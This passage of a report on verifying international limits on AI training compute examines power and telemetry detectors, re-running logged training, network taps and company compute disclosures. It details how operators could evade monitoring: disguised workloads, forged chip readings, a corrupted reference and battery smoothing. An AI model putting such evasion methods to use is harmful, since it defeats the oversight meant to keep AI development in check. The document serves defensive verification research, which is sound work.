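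*OPEN-1B* (2026) removes the need for a tolerance. Its developers fixed the order of every calculation in a distributed training run and released the model with all its data, code and checkpoints. Anyone can repeat any step on a single ordinary machine and get a bit-for-bit identical result. This would greatly help a registry because a single mismatch would be evidence of a false record or a fault, and rounding would no longer cause honest segments to fail.

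These training runs are far smaller than those a cap would prohibit. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/150,000 of MIRI's cap. The developers also cooperated, except in attacks that the researchers staged. For inference, Karvonen and colleagues have released a tool that works with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, so inspectors could already use it on open models.

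The parts that connect these records to a whole data centre exist only as designs. Nobody has built Shavit's memory-sampling system or operated a trusted cluster for rival governments. Compute accounting for a full site is still a set of formulas with large error margins. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their traffic recorder in a few months, but their design leaves the re-running to a separate facility.

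Companies could begin testing the procedure without a treaty. Shavit suggests they publish hashes of their large training runs and help one another check the records. This would show how often honest records fail the checks and how much the checks cost at full scale, though it wouldn't prove that a company had no other runs.

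## Hardware tests of telling training from inference

An operator can hide a training run by leaving it out of the records. If the operator has declared the cluster inference-only, sensors on the chips could expose such a run, because training and inference load a chip differently. Three experiments tested this on real hardware in 2026. All recognised ordinary training very reliably, but none measured how large a run was.

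### Why training leaves a pattern

In each training step, the chip does a forward pass, then a backward pass with about twice as many operations, and then updates the parameters. The update involves little arithmetic and mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip draws less current during it. A training run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the cycle of forward and backward passes in 1,788 fine-tuning runs by reading each chip's power draw ten times a second. The forward pass appears as a short burst of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more uneven stretch. Power drops to a low plateau whenever the software saves a checkpoint.

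In a further 405 runs, this time of inference, power rose briefly while the chips processed a prompt, because they handle all its tokens at once. It fell while they generated the answer one token at a time, because they then spend much of their time fetching data from memory. On a server that always handles the same number of requests, this pattern repeats fairly regularly, as the training cycle does. A detector therefore has to recognise the shape of the training cycle and can't rely on repetition alone.

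How hard a chip is working isn't enough to tell training from other work either. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 35% of them, arithmetic per byte of memory traffic fell within the range for training.

### Built-in readings on nine models of chip

NVIDIA's chips have built-in sensors that their owners can read without slowing the chips down. Rahman and Tajdari took nine of these readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the chip's link to the rest of the computer. None of these readings reveals a model's parameters, data or code.

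The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of which the researchers tried to disguise as other work. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

Software reduced each 30-second window of readings to 166 numbers, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, then learned from labelled examples. On runs left out of those examples, it classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

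The 98.2% is partly due to the classifier having already seen other runs with the same disguises. To test unfamiliar ones, Rahman and Tajdari grouped the disguises into 20 families and left out one family at a time. Average accuracy fell to 92.2%, with five families below 90%. The hardest disguises were two families from an attacker who had a copy of an earlier version of the classifier. The final version recognised 87% of one family and 43% of the other. It caught at least 99.6% of the disguises that spread training over several chips in a server.

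Under a treaty, it could be normal for an attacker to have a copy of the classifier, which Rahman and Tajdari describe as a disaster scenario. A state will want to know what any monitoring device in its data centres does, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both sides vet the designs of such devices and make them open source. If the detection software were made open source too, every operator would have a copy.

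The results also assume that the operator can't alter the readings. Someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them on current chips, including the H100, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026). A cloud company could still use the classifier on its customers, because it controls the host. A verifier monitoring a state's own data centre would need chips with a protected path for the readings, a signature on each reading and proof that the monitoring software was genuine.

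Such protections may be hard to add to chips already in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that flaws in a chip's security hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and puts the price of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion. To avoid this problem, Monfared and colleagues tested a method in which a verifier sends the chip small tasks and times the answers. Slow answers suggest that the chip is busy with other work, but don't show whether that work is training.

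### False alarms at a large site

Suppose 100,000 chips run only inference. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, the classifier would flag about 3,060 of them as training in any 30-second window.

How much this matters depends on whether the mistakes recur on the same chips. If they are random, the verifier can wait for three flagged windows in a row, which would leave only about three chips under suspicion at a time. But if one kind of inference always looks like training, the same 3,060 chips will stay flagged however long the verifier waits. Inspectors couldn't dismiss those flags as noise, because at 40% utilisation 3,060 H100s could finish a run at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in nine and a half days, or 38 such runs in a year.

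A real violation would be hard to pick out from a single window. If 1,000 of the chips were secretly training, the classifier would flag 989 of them and wrongly flag about 3,030 others, so only about a quarter of the flags would be right.

Monitoring a chip for longer should make training easier to detect, even when it is well disguised. If the classifier recognises training in 43% of windows, it would flag about 51 of the 120 windows in an hour, compared with about four for a chip that is not training. This assumes that both rates stay constant over the hour. Rahman and Tajdari's runs lasted under three minutes on average, which is too short to test that assumption.

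The figure of 3,060 is an illustration and could be far from the number at a real site. The 3.06% covers all non-training work, not only inference. The classifier made almost no mistakes on undisguised work of kinds it already knew, but the tests didn't include a server answering many users at once, which is how a commercial inference site normally operates. A regulator could adjust the classifier to raise fewer false alarms, but the classifier would then miss more training.

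### A probe on the power cable

Some of the disguises increased power use outside the AI chip, which the chip's own readings did not show. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's total power with a smart plug and found that the parts other than the AI chip used 180 to 230 watts during several of the disguises, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary work.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used only an off-chip sensor, a current probe clamped around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. It took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. A verifier could own such a probe, so the operator couldn't forge its readings in software.

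The test used 930 recordings of undisguised work: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other computing. The AI work used 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. A random forest sorted the recordings into these three classes with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data, whereas labelling everything as training would have scored 55%. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update, during which the current dipped.

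Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They trained the detector on three disguises at a time and tested it on the one left out. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% under the fourth, a range that reflects differences between the 17 models.

Detection of the fourth disguise rose to at least 98% when the researchers added a rule that looks for the dip in current. They designed the rule after finding that this disguise worked, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the rule would catch a new one. The rule also increased false alarms by about 2.5 percentage points on recordings that hadn't been used to calibrate it. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would mean about 2,500 more chips wrongly flagged at a time.

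(Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results with an average of 98.2% for the built-in readings. That was Rahman and Tajdari's overall accuracy, and the average on unfamiliar disguises was 92.2%.)

The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. On a cluster of 1,000 H100s, a disguised run at MIRI's cap would take 40 to 95 days instead of 29. A patient government might accept the delay, though a longer run gives inspectors and whistleblowers more time to discover it.

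The experiment covered only part of inference, because in every inference recording the chip processed prompts but never generated an answer. This made the comparison demanding, since processing a prompt is much like the forward pass of training. But a verifier can infer little from the 97% result about a busy chatbot, whose chips also spend a lot of time generating answers.

Operators may also object to such a sensitive probe. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers recovered a model's design, and even its parameters, from a chip's physical emissions. A slower probe might reveal less, and the detector still reached 95% accuracy at about 38,000 readings a second. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes letting operators limit how much data the sensors send out, inspect how the sensors are made and take apart a random sample.

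### A check that learns only the declared work

A detector that learns from examples of cheating may miss a method the verifier never thought of. Scher and Thiergart suggested having it learn from permitted work instead. Inspectors would get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips were running approved workloads and record readings from them. Later, without access to the code, they would investigate any readings that didn't match those records. Scher and Thiergart expected that a state could fool a general classifier, but thought this version could be ready within two years.

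Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a current probe on one H200 GPU could be used to tell training from declared inference work. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. Software learned the current's pattern during this work, and separate recordings of declared work were used to set the threshold for an alarm. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained a complete training step, including windows in which the training was disguised in one of five ways.

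Kimpson also ran the check continuously on a day of recordings in which episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, were hidden among declared inference. The check detected all 188 episodes that could be scored. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For the other 141, the median delay before detection was 3.0 seconds.

The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time and never processed prompts. It spent those 28 minutes generating answers without triggering an alarm, which is too short a test to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 chips.

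Kimpson also fitted an ordinary classifier to recordings from the same chip, including examples of training. It too caught all 188 episodes, and it did nearly as well as the check on most of the disguises. The check's success may therefore be due as much to learning from that chip's recordings as to what it learned from them.

Detectors trained on other data did worse. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors from their published data and tested them on the new recordings. The detector trained on disguised workloads labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other, trained without them, wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prompt reading but completely missed the hardest hidden run. The rebuilt detectors were somewhat less accurate than the originals, which may partly explain these results.

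| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readings | Nine built-in readings, once a second | Current, 10 million times a second | Current, 200,000 times a second |
| Hardware | Nine models of chip, up to eight chips in a server | One H200 | One H200 |
| Largest model trained | 70 billion parameters | 21 billion | 168 million |
| Detection of unfamiliar disguises | 92% on average, 43% for the hardest family | At least 99% for three, 48–88% for the fourth | At least 99.9% for all five |
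| What the verifier has to trust | The chip's own readings | The probe | The probe and the recordings of declared work |

The last column looks best partly because Kimpson didn't test the kind of disguise that gave the other two detectors the most trouble. Also, none of the five disguises adapted to the check.

The recordings of declared work, known as the reference, are the method's weak point. If inspectors leave a declared workload out of the reference entirely, the check fails, but they would soon notice. With only answer-writing in the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle.

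A corrupted reference can make the check fail without the verifier noticing. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the check no longer flagged any of the hidden run that was hardest to detect, and it raised no extra alarms on declared work. It still caught more than 99% of ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it with ordinary training would be falsely reassured. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and test the check with training that closely resembles the permitted work.

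The recordings also have to span several days. In a rough test, a reference recorded over a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same work on other days. A company that serves many models and often changes its software would need far more recordings than Kimpson made, and nobody has measured how the cost would grow.

An alarm from this check means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time while the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but doesn't by itself prove a violation.

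### Recognising training and measuring its size

All three experiments test whether a chip is training, but none measures the size of a training run. In the earlier example of the 1,000-chip cluster, the eight permitted runs could produce nearly the same flags over a month as the one prohibited run, because the detectors cannot detect where one run ends and the next begins.

At best, the flags would give inspectors a total of chip-hours spent on training. Depending on utilisation, the same number of chip-hours could mean training compute above or below MIRI's cap. A power meter wouldn't resolve this ambiguity, since Kimpson and colleagues found that energy use alone puts only a loose limit on hidden computation.

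A training detector, like an energy meter, is more useful at sites that declare no training, because any confirmed training then contradicts the declaration. For sites that do declare training, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes accounting for compute with physical sensors, which would look for chips that use more power than their declared work needs or take suspiciously long to do it.

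Permitted fine-tuning complicates even this use. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning has the same forward pass, backward pass and update as any other training. MIRI's agreement lets companies do small fine-tuning runs without reporting them, so a site that offered fine-tuning to its customers would repeatedly set off a detector that flags all training.

Adding fine-tuning to Kimpson's reference would stop the alarms, but it could also make the check miss other training. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of the recordings that the software learned from, the software no longer flagged any part of a separate full fine-tuning run. It still flagged LoRA, a lighter method of fine-tuning. The check could therefore distinguish some kinds of training from others, but a company that declared one full fine-tuning job might be able to run others unnoticed.

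None of the three sets of recordings includes reinforcement learning, which spends most of its time generating attempts at tasks, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training. A detector would be right to label this generation as inference, but it would probably count towards a training run under MIRI's definition. Readings of the chip's power can't show whether the outputs were then used for training.

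### Beyond a single server

None of the experiments used more than one server, whereas a large run connects thousands. Training may be easier to recognise at that scale. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chips in a large run compute and pause nearly in step, and that an H100's power falls by about 80% while they exchange data. It estimates that the power used by a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. The tests on single chips couldn't include these pauses. Rahman and Tajdari's good results with several chips in one server also suggest that training is easier to recognise when it uses more chips.

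The experiments used only NVIDIA chips. An agreement with China would also have to cover Huawei's chips, and one that covered American companies would have to include the chips Google and Amazon design. Rahman and Tajdari expect similar readings to be available on other chips but haven't tested any. They also left out ways of disguising workloads with custom low-level code, which a government's engineers could write.

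Fitting and guarding a probe on each of 100,000 chips would be a large undertaking. A verifier is more likely to get a meter on a rack or on the building's supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) have so far tested this kind of metering only in simulation (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*).

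## Continuous monitoring or periodic declarations: evidence from simulated facilities

A registry can monitor clusters continuously or rely on fortnightly, quarterly or annual reports from their operators. The choice matters more the faster a cluster can exceed the cap on training compute. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs seven hours to reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so it could finish 48 prohibited runs between fortnightly reports.

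A run that lasts longer than the reporting interval must be under way on at least one reporting date, which gives inspectors a chance to stop it. The table gives the size of the largest cluster that would take longer than the interval to reach the compute cap, assuming 40% utilisation.

| Reporting interval | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks | 2,100 chips | 210,000 chips |
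| Quarter | 320 chips | 32,000 chips |
| Year | 80 chips | 8,000 chips |

Fortnightly reports could give useful warning under a high cap, but under MIRI's cap they could come too late at any cluster with more than about 2,100 chips. These figures also depend on honest reporting. An operator that means to cheat will leave the run out of its report, and inspectors will need more time to find the omission by sampling records.

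### When it is enough to find out afterwards

Late discovery can still deter cheating. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, borrows a condition from research on computer security. A party that wants to keep its cheating secret will hold back if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a state expects the penalty for discovery to be five times the value of the run, a chance of detection above 20% should be enough to deter it. It makes no difference whether inspectors find the run within seven hours or after three months, as long as the sanctions still harm the state.

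The evidence has to survive until inspectors check it. If the operator has committed hashes and kept its checkpoints, inspectors can re-run segments long after the training ended. They can also check old records with newer software, whose tests a cheating operator can't know in advance. If the finished model is still at the site, the international body can order the operator to delete it. But a model with 70 billion parameters takes up only about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, so after three months nobody could be sure that no copy had left.

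Late discovery does little against a state that plans to leave the agreement anyway. It also fails if one copy of a model could do irreversible harm, which is the danger MIRI has in mind. Some evidence also disappears unless somebody records it at the time. Nobody can measure in March how a building's power use varied in January. A verifier who wants that evidence needs a meter that records continuously, even if inspectors read it only once a quarter.

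### The rhythm of training in a building's power

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter of this kind on the power supply to a rack or a whole facility. They tested whether it could reveal a large training run at a site that had declared inference.

The chips in a large training run calculate together and then pause to exchange data. In the simulation, their power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Each cycle takes about a second, and calculation takes up 55% to 80% of it, so the building's power demand rises and falls regularly. Servers that answer customers' requests don't show this pattern, because requests join and leave the batch at every step.

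One job in the simulated facility used 90% of the AI chips' peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The main job was either a large training run or inference, so the detector had to detect a large training run while smaller ones were also running.

The rhythm of a real run wanders, which makes it harder to find. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves:

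1. Cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power oscillates at 23 different rates between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz).
3. Pick one rate per frame, so that the sequence follows strong oscillations without jumping about.
4. Flag the recording if the sequence scores above a threshold.

The score is:

score = (total strength along the sequence − total size of the jumps) ÷ number of frames

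Strength is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chosen oscillation's power to the median power in that frame. Each move to the next rate up or down subtracts one point from the score. A rhythm that drifts slowly keeps a high score because the sequence can follow it. Inference also yields a best sequence, but it only links chance fluctuations. In one example, that sequence scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

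Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of inference recordings would exceed it. The tracker then detected every undisguised run when the rhythm drifted moderately, and 96% when it drifted most. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 59% with slight drift and 23% with more drift. A theoretical detector given the exact statistics of both workloads detected every run, so the tracker has little room to improve on undisguised training.

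The meter can be much slower than the probe that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped to a single chip's cables, which took 10 million readings a second. It needs to take at least two readings a second (2 Hz), each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second had nearly the same effect, because the rises and falls cancel out. A meter that sharply filters out oscillations too fast for its sampling rate would need about 3.4 readings a second.

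Equipment between the chips and the meter can also make detection harder. If it almost completely suppresses oscillations near the middle of the search range, detection falls to between 45% and 63%. Some operators may install batteries to smooth their demand and help the power grid, and a large enough battery would flatten the signal completely. The verifier would then need a meter between the battery and the chips.

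### What a disguise costs

Kimpson and colleagues next considered an operator who knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification. They tried eight disguises at 46 settings, and at 43 of those settings the tracker still caught at least 95% of recordings. The most effective setting hid the activity in 55% of five-minute recordings, and a variant they devised later did so in 73%.

Neither of these two disguises slowed the chips down, but both made training less effective. In tests on a model with 30 million parameters, the disguise that escaped detection in 55% of recordings needed 267% more computation to reach the same error as ordinary training. The stronger disguise needed only 93% more, or 81% after some tuning, so a developer trying to cheat would have no good reason to use the weaker one. The extra computation could be quite different for a large model. Even at this small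 scale, a standard formula had predicted 163% for the weaker disguise, well below the measured 267%.

A disguise that works for five minutes may not work for a day, so Kimpson and colleagues combined evidence over time. They ranked each recording against 5,000 recordings of permitted work and multiplied a running total by 1 ÷ (2√p), where p is the share of permitted recordings that scored at least as high. A recording that ranks in the top 1% multiplies the total by at least five, while a typical one multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000.

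They simulated 200 day-long runs under each disguise:

| Time since the run began | Caught, weaker disguise (267% more computation) | Caught, stronger disguise (93% more) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

For nearly all the runs that went undetected for a whole day, the evidence was not building up, so this test would never have caught them.

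These times are uncomfortably close to the seven hours that a 100,000-chip cluster needs to reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The disguise doesn't slow the chips, so a disguised run would reach the cap just as quickly, and in about a quarter of cases it would do so before any alarm sounded. However, it would produce a worse model than an undisguised run of the same size. Matching an ordinary run at the cap would take 1.93 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 13 and a half hours. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, the run would take at least 29 days to reach it, and an alarm on the first day would leave plenty of time to act.

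False alarms look manageable in the simulation. The day-long test allows a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and permitted work set it off on three of 2,000 simulated days. The running total shrinks during long stretches of permitted work, so a verifier would have to restart the test regularly, perhaps every day. At 0.1% per site per day, 100 sites would produce about one false alarm every ten days.

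### Real buildings and other rhythms

All of these recordings are simulated. Ko and Zhu, who study power grids, based the training part of the simulator on published measurements, but they couldn't test it against a whole facility because operators keep such data private. Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against real servers. When they measured a single A100, the training rhythm changed its power by only about 0.4%, because one chip has no others to exchange data with. The detection rates therefore depend on large power swings that occur across many chips at the same time. Jensen and colleagues' figures for large runs suggest that such swings exist, but nobody has yet tried the tracker on them.

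The false-alarm rate is the least certain number, because it depends on what else happens at the site. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues gave three classifiers recordings of five kinds of non-training activity with a similar rhythm to training, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals and the chips' own power-management cycle. Each classifier labelled at least 97% of these recordings as training. An honest site could easily produce a similar pattern, for instance by running a long series of evaluations in equal batches. A faster meter wouldn't help, because power use can follow the same pattern during training and other activity.

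Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of the periodic noise their own instruments produce, and a verifier could keep a similar list of harmless periodic signals for each facility. However, inspectors would need access to the hardware to make the list, and an operator who knew what was on it could exploit it.

Like the detectors for single chips, the tracker would also flag permitted training, and it can't measure a run's size. The simulation left out runs in which the chips don't work in step and runs whose rhythm falls outside the search range.

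The simulation also did not include a training run that uses a small share of a site otherwise busy with inference. A run using a tenth of a 100,000-chip site could reach MIRI's cap in under three days. A meter on the building's main supply might miss such a run, so large sites would probably need a meter on each row of racks.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

Of four possible sources of continuous data, power reveals the least about a cluster's work, but the other three require more trust or more intrusive equipment.

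| Source | What it can record | Whom or what the verifier has to trust | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in chip logs | Each chip's activity, including its code and memory | The chip's maker and suppliers | Some security features are common, but rival states could probably defeat them |
| Sealed devices beside the chip | Snapshots of memory, and links to other chips | The device and its casing | Under two years to design and test, by a 2024 estimate |
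| Network taps | Data that enters or leaves the site, or passes between chips | Its own taps, and checks that no cable avoids them | Parts for fibre cables are on sale; taps for copper need at least a year before manufacture |
| Power meters | Total power over time | Its own meter and the wiring | Suitable meters are simple; the analysis works in simulation |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates chip logs as the most informative source, with potentially the smallest margin of error. But the verifier has to trust hardware from a rival's suppliers. Cankaya's system overview describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by altering only the traces of other elements in its silicon, which even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust,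 and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya advises researchers to stop trying to build AI chips that rivals would both trust.

With a sealed device, the verifier doesn't have to rely entirely on the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside the chip and either saves snapshots of the chip's memory or controls which other chips it can work with. The casing can destroy the chip if it detects tampering. The device gives the verifier a detailed record, but both sides have to trust the new processor, and the operator has to accept a device that can disable its hardware. They estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

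Network taps need less mutual trust. A tap copies the data on a cable without interrupting it. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes a design in which the tap sends hashes of the data to the verifier and the operator keeps the data itself. A glass splitter gives the operator an identical copy of whatever the tap sends, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Each side relies on its own electronics and on simple optical parts that both can inspect.

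A tap where cables leave the building records instructions, customers' prompts and the model's answers. A tap between racks can also record the exchanges that a distributed training run needs, but not traffic that stays inside one rack. Both are useless if the operator has another route for its data, so taps require guards, cabling inspections and defences against signals hidden in permitted traffic.

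Inspectors could also monitor a site in person, without waiting for new devices. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside leading AI companies. The inspectors would have physical access to the hardware and could question employees and read internal messages, work logs and code. This is probably the fastest way to begin continuous monitoring, but it is also by far the most intrusive, since a rival country's inspectors would see nearly everything that the technical designs try to protect.

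### Progress in 2026

Several groups have moved from designs to hardware this year. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps with re-running workloads on a rack of H200s and checks inference using Karvonen and colleagues' method. Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures. This should produce better evidence than having designers attack their own system.

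*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers had mostly agreed on a basic design, in which the operator declares its workloads and the verifier checks them with devices outside the chips and a closely guarded verification cluster. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* originally left open whether anyone could retrofit such checks at short notice, but a later edit calls this feasible and predicts prototypes of some measures within a few months. In its suggestions for further work on *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says that some preparation for converting data centres to inference only is under way, but that more is needed.

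None of this gives governments a system they could rely on today. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that, without substantial further research, operators could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip monitoring. Cankaya sets deployment within weeks or months as a design requirement but doesn't claim to have met it.

### Cost, secrecy and risk

The cost of equipment is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Cankaya estimates that taps at the boundary would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, and optical taps inside it about 0.2% to 1.5%. At $30,000 per H100, the chips in a 100,000-chip site cost $3 billion. Based on the price of the chips alone, the boundary taps would cost less than $300,000 and the internal ones between $6 million and $45 million. Cankaya aims to keep the cost of the whole system below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and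 ideally below 1%. Guards, inspectors and re-running would add annual costs.

Secrecy is a bigger problem. A quarterly report can give only totals, whereas a live power feed could show a rival when a site is busy and when it has broken down. An operator could reduce this risk by keeping the readings on site and sending out only alarms. Taps handle far more sensitive data, including customers' prompts, and any device added to a network gives attackers another target. Cankaya would therefore keep the taps' logic fixed and very simple, and do all complicated analysis in an isolated room inside the operator's facility.

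Periodic declarations avoid most of these risks, but only because they give inspectors less evidence. Inspectors who want to re-run segments need the same protected room whether they visit daily or quarterly.

### Alarms that lead back to the records

A registry can combine continuous recording with occasional inspection. Cankaya's design records everything and later audits a random sample. MIRI likewise lists workload logs, re-running a fraction of the work, and classification by power and network traffic. At a site that had declared only inference, a power meter could tell inspectors which records to open first:

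1. The operator logs every job and sends the verifier dated hashes as the work proceeds.
2. Meters record power continuously, and software on site looks for the rhythm of training.
3. After an alarm, inspectors choose a few segments at random from the logs for that period and re-run them.
4. If the results match and explain the rhythm, inspectors close the case and add the workload to the site's list of known causes.
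5. If they don't, inspectors get wider access under rules agreed in advance.

An alarm makes sampling far more efficient. Without one, inspectors at a 100,000-chip site would have to re-run about 3,700 segments from the year's records to have a 95% chance of exposing one run at MIRI's cap. That run would account for 29% of a single day's segments, so if an alarm points to the right day, re-running nine segments from that day gives the same chance. At 70 chip-hours per segment, investigating a false alarm would take only about 630 chip-hours.

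Random checks would have to continue on days without an alarm, because the meter misses some disguised runs. Suppose the meter misses the strongest disguise 13% of the time, as it did in the day-long simulation, and inspectors re-run 1,000 random segments a year. Those checks would have a 55% chance of exposing a run that the meter had missed, which would raise the overall chance of detection from 87% to about 94%. This assumes that the simulated rates hold in a real building and that false segments always fail the test.

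Some alarms will remain unexplained, because a mismatch could come from cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the verifier's own software. Cankaya warns that monitoring will deter nobody if operators can always blame a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. Under the design, an operator therefore fails the check outright if it can't produce a record matching its hash. If the record matches its hash but the re-run gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because the cause could be either a false record or a technical fault.

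## Accounting for a company's whole fleet: the 2026 disclosure proposals

Meters and re-runs check one site at a time, but a large AI company uses many sites, some of them rented. In November 2026, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project proposed verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), in which each company would account for all its computation together, publish the result and let an outside auditor check it. Companies could begin without a treaty or even a law.

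VCAD is meant to slow the development of more capable AI, which Lifland and his colleagues call pacing, not to enforce a cap on individual runs. Still, the records behind each disclosure resemble those a treaty registry would need, and companies could create them before any treaty exists.

### From a log of jobs to a published split

The company starts with a database of all its work, measured in chip-hours. Dean and Larsen divide the work into four kinds. Every entry gives the type of chip and the time window, along with the following details:

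| Kind of work | Who is responsible | What else the entry contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets; links to any jobs and AI agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
| Inference for customers | The customer's access key or login | Model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the output feeds into training |
| Inference inside the company | The access key | The same, plus links to any research jobs it launched |
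| Monitoring for misuse | The job's owner | Model, number of tokens, transcript, link to the work being monitored |

The company omits transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid it from storing their data. For those customers, an auditor could still see which model ran, how many tokens it processed and whether the output feeds into training, but not the prompts or responses.

Some of these details would be useful to a treaty inspector. The note on whether outputs feed into training would help identify synthetic data, which MIRI's definitions don't cover. The links between jobs could show that a series of small runs belonged to one process. But research entries don't have to name a model, and no entry has to give a starting checkpoint or a FLOP total. An inspector enforcing a cap on runs would need all three, plus the utilisation of each job.

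Next, the company would convert its chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the work by whether it advances capabilities. AI classifiers would do some of the sorting, and people would do the rest. Dean and Larsen count anything that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. This includes training better models, experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and any internal inference that supports these activities.

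The company then estimates its idle computation, which covers downtime, new racks not yet in use, and spare chips kept ready for breakdowns. The first column below is an invented example of the resulting split. The second is Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has moved computation away from capabilities research. The last column converts the first into the number of runs per year at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming a fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation.

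| Use | Before | After | Equivalent runs a year, before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% | 800 |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 238 |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | 1% | 25 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% | 50 |
| Other research | 4% | 11% | 50 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 88 |

Dean and Larsen describe the third row as part of the second, but the shares add up to 100% only if the two rows are separate. The first and third rows add up to the total for capabilities, which is 66% before the change and 20% after it.

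These categories are coarse for enforcing a low training cap. The 7% in the idle row is a modest allowance for spares and breakdowns, but those chip-hours would be enough for nearly 90 prohibited runs. The published split also wouldn't show whether the 64% went into one enormous run or thousands of experiments. A treaty inspector would need to see the log itself.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks. It would include the conversion ratios, the method, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computation they used.

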